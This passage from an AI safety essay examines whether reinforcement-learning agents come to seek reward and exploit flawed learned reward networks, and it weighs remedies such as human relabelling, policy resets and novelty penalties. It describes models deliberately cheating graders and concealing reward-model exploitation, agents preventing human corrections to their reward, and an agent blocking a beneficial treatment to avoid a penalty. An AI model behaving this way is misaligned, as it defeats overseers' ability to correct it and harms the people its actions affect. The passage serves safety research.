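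Højmark and colleagues point out that the trend comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The training on invented documents may also have changed more than the intended beliefs. Their definition doesn't distinguish a model that wants reward for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else. For premise 3, this matters little while a grader is present, because both kinds of model would seek high scores. Without a grader, they might behave very differently.

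Other evidence suggests that models represent their graders. A shorter account of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), mentions a monitor of internal activity that detected grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8. The account acknowledges that awareness isn't the same as reward-seeking. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* reports that recent models often reason about how people evaluate them and deliberately cheat, whereas older systems usually found exploits by accident.

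The closest match to the agent in the argument is a language model released by Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), who deliberately trained it to exploit the biases of reward models and conceal that it was doing so. This shows that training can instil such a goal, but not that ordinary training would. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) argues that anyone who finds reward-seeking plausible should take several similar motives just as seriously, and that these carry different risks. Evidence that a model doesn't seek reward itself would therefore not rule out these other motives.

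### How bad would these outcomes be?

The argument for premise 4 is that people need quite specific conditions to live well, and most ways of rearranging the world would not provide them. But the agent chooses the strange outcomes with the highest scores rather than choosing at random, and a network that has learned much of what people want may give its highest scores to outcomes close to good ones. Even the picture from the Dalmatian search looked more like a Dalmatian than random noise does.

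Whether being nearly right is good enough depends on what is wrong. A treatment plan with only the dose wrong resembles a good plan by most measures, but it could kill the patient.

The behaviour that learned rewards overrated in experiments has mostly been useless rather than dangerous, such as gibberish, unnecessary lists, and a robot arm that folded up and spun. This fits the view that such failures just make a system less useful. They also appear early, because exploiting a bad score doesn't take much intelligence, and companies have a commercial reason to fix them. But these systems had little ability to harm anyone, so the experiments can't show how much harm a more powerful agent would do.

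Harm could also come indirectly. If training rewards bad behaviour for a while, it might strengthen a part of the policy that works against the designers, and later corrections might conceal that part instead of removing it. Højmark and colleagues cite experiments in which training models on obvious reward hacking made them behave worse in unrelated situations. These results make indirect harm plausible, but they don't show that most overrated outcomes are bad.

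### Being right about the current policy

One reply to FAR AI is that, at any point in training, a reward network only has to be right most of the time about what the current policy does. People keep judging the policy's latest behaviour, and each round of judgements corrects the network on that behaviour. The policy can then improve a little further before it needs more judgements. A strong enough search could always find terrible errors on other behaviour, but nobody runs that search. Once training ends, the designers deploy the policy and may never use the network again.

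This describes ordinary practice fairly well. The Atari experiments support it, since agents persistently exploited their reward networks only after the researchers stopped collecting labels. A KL penalty also helps by keeping the policy near behaviour that people have already judged. On this view, exploitable errors mainly increase the number of labels that training needs.

FAR AI agrees that fresh human feedback helps, but warns that the main system may exploit the reward network faster than people can correct it, or may learn to fool the people too. Getting enough labels could also become a serious problem. Reinforcement learning on today's language models may mostly bring out abilities they already have, which takes relatively little feedback. Teaching a model to outperform every human at a task might take far more training, and designers would then have to rely on the network for longer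 between human judgements.

The reply also assumes that the policy changes gradually. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan et al., 2022) found that more capable agents usually exploited faulty rewards more. In some cases, behaviour changed abruptly at a certain level of capability and the true reward dropped sharply. An agent that plans could change even more suddenly, going in one step from behaviour people have judged to behaviour they haven't. It might also foresee that people will lower the score of its plan once they see the result. If that correction would reduce the agent's score under the current network, the agent has a reason to prevent it.

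How much a reward network's errors matter depends on whether people can recover from them. Suppose the current policy carries out 10,000 plans, and each has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of being overrated by the network. If an overrated plan only produces a bad answer, someone can label it and continue. If every overrated plan causes irreversible harm, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63 per cent.

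Where mistakes are irreversible, designers could have a network check each plan before the agent carries it out and block, for example, every plan that scores below 5 on a scale from 0 to 10. For safety, the network only has to score every disastrous plan below 5. It can overrate an excellent plan without doing harm, and underrating a good plan only wastes an opportunity. This requirement is much weaker than being right everywhere, but it covers every plan the agent could come up with, including plans it chose because they score well.

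As another safeguard, designers could return the policy to its last saved version each time they correct the reward network. They would train the policy on the current network, collect human judgements of what it does, retrain the network, reset the policy, and repeat until people approve of the result. The final policy would then never learn from the rewards they later found to be wrong. This would probably need many more labels than ordinary training. It would work for written answers or behaviour in a simulator, but resetting the policy can't undo what an agent has done in the world.

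### What the remedies would make an agent want

If the five premises hold, the usual remedies may not be enough. All the members of an ensemble might overrate the same outcome, and an agent that maximises their lowest score is pursuing a goal that differs systematically from the true reward.

A limit on policy drift may still allow a harmful series of actions that gets a high score. Designers could allow only actions they have checked in advance, but the agent might then be too limited to be useful.

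Designers could also penalise the agent for searching for inputs that the network overrates. They would have to distinguish that search from the ordinary search for good plans, which they want the agent to do. The agent would still have a reason to look for a form of search that avoids the penalty.

Penalising outcomes that a detector flags as unfamiliar looks more promising, because recognising that something is strange is easier than judging how good it is. But the agent then has an incentive to find bad outcomes that the detector classifies as familiar. The penalty also changes the agent's objective to getting high reward in a world that stays familiar, when the designers already had a correct measure of the true reward and only needed the network to match it.

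Suppose the current world has a reward of 2, and a new medical treatment would raise that to 5. The network scores both correctly, but the treatment brings a novelty penalty of 4, so the agent's total falls to 1 if people adopt it. The agent therefore does better by preventing doctors from using the treatment. Penalizing the agent only for changes it causes would remove this incentive, but the agent would still avoid developing the treatment.
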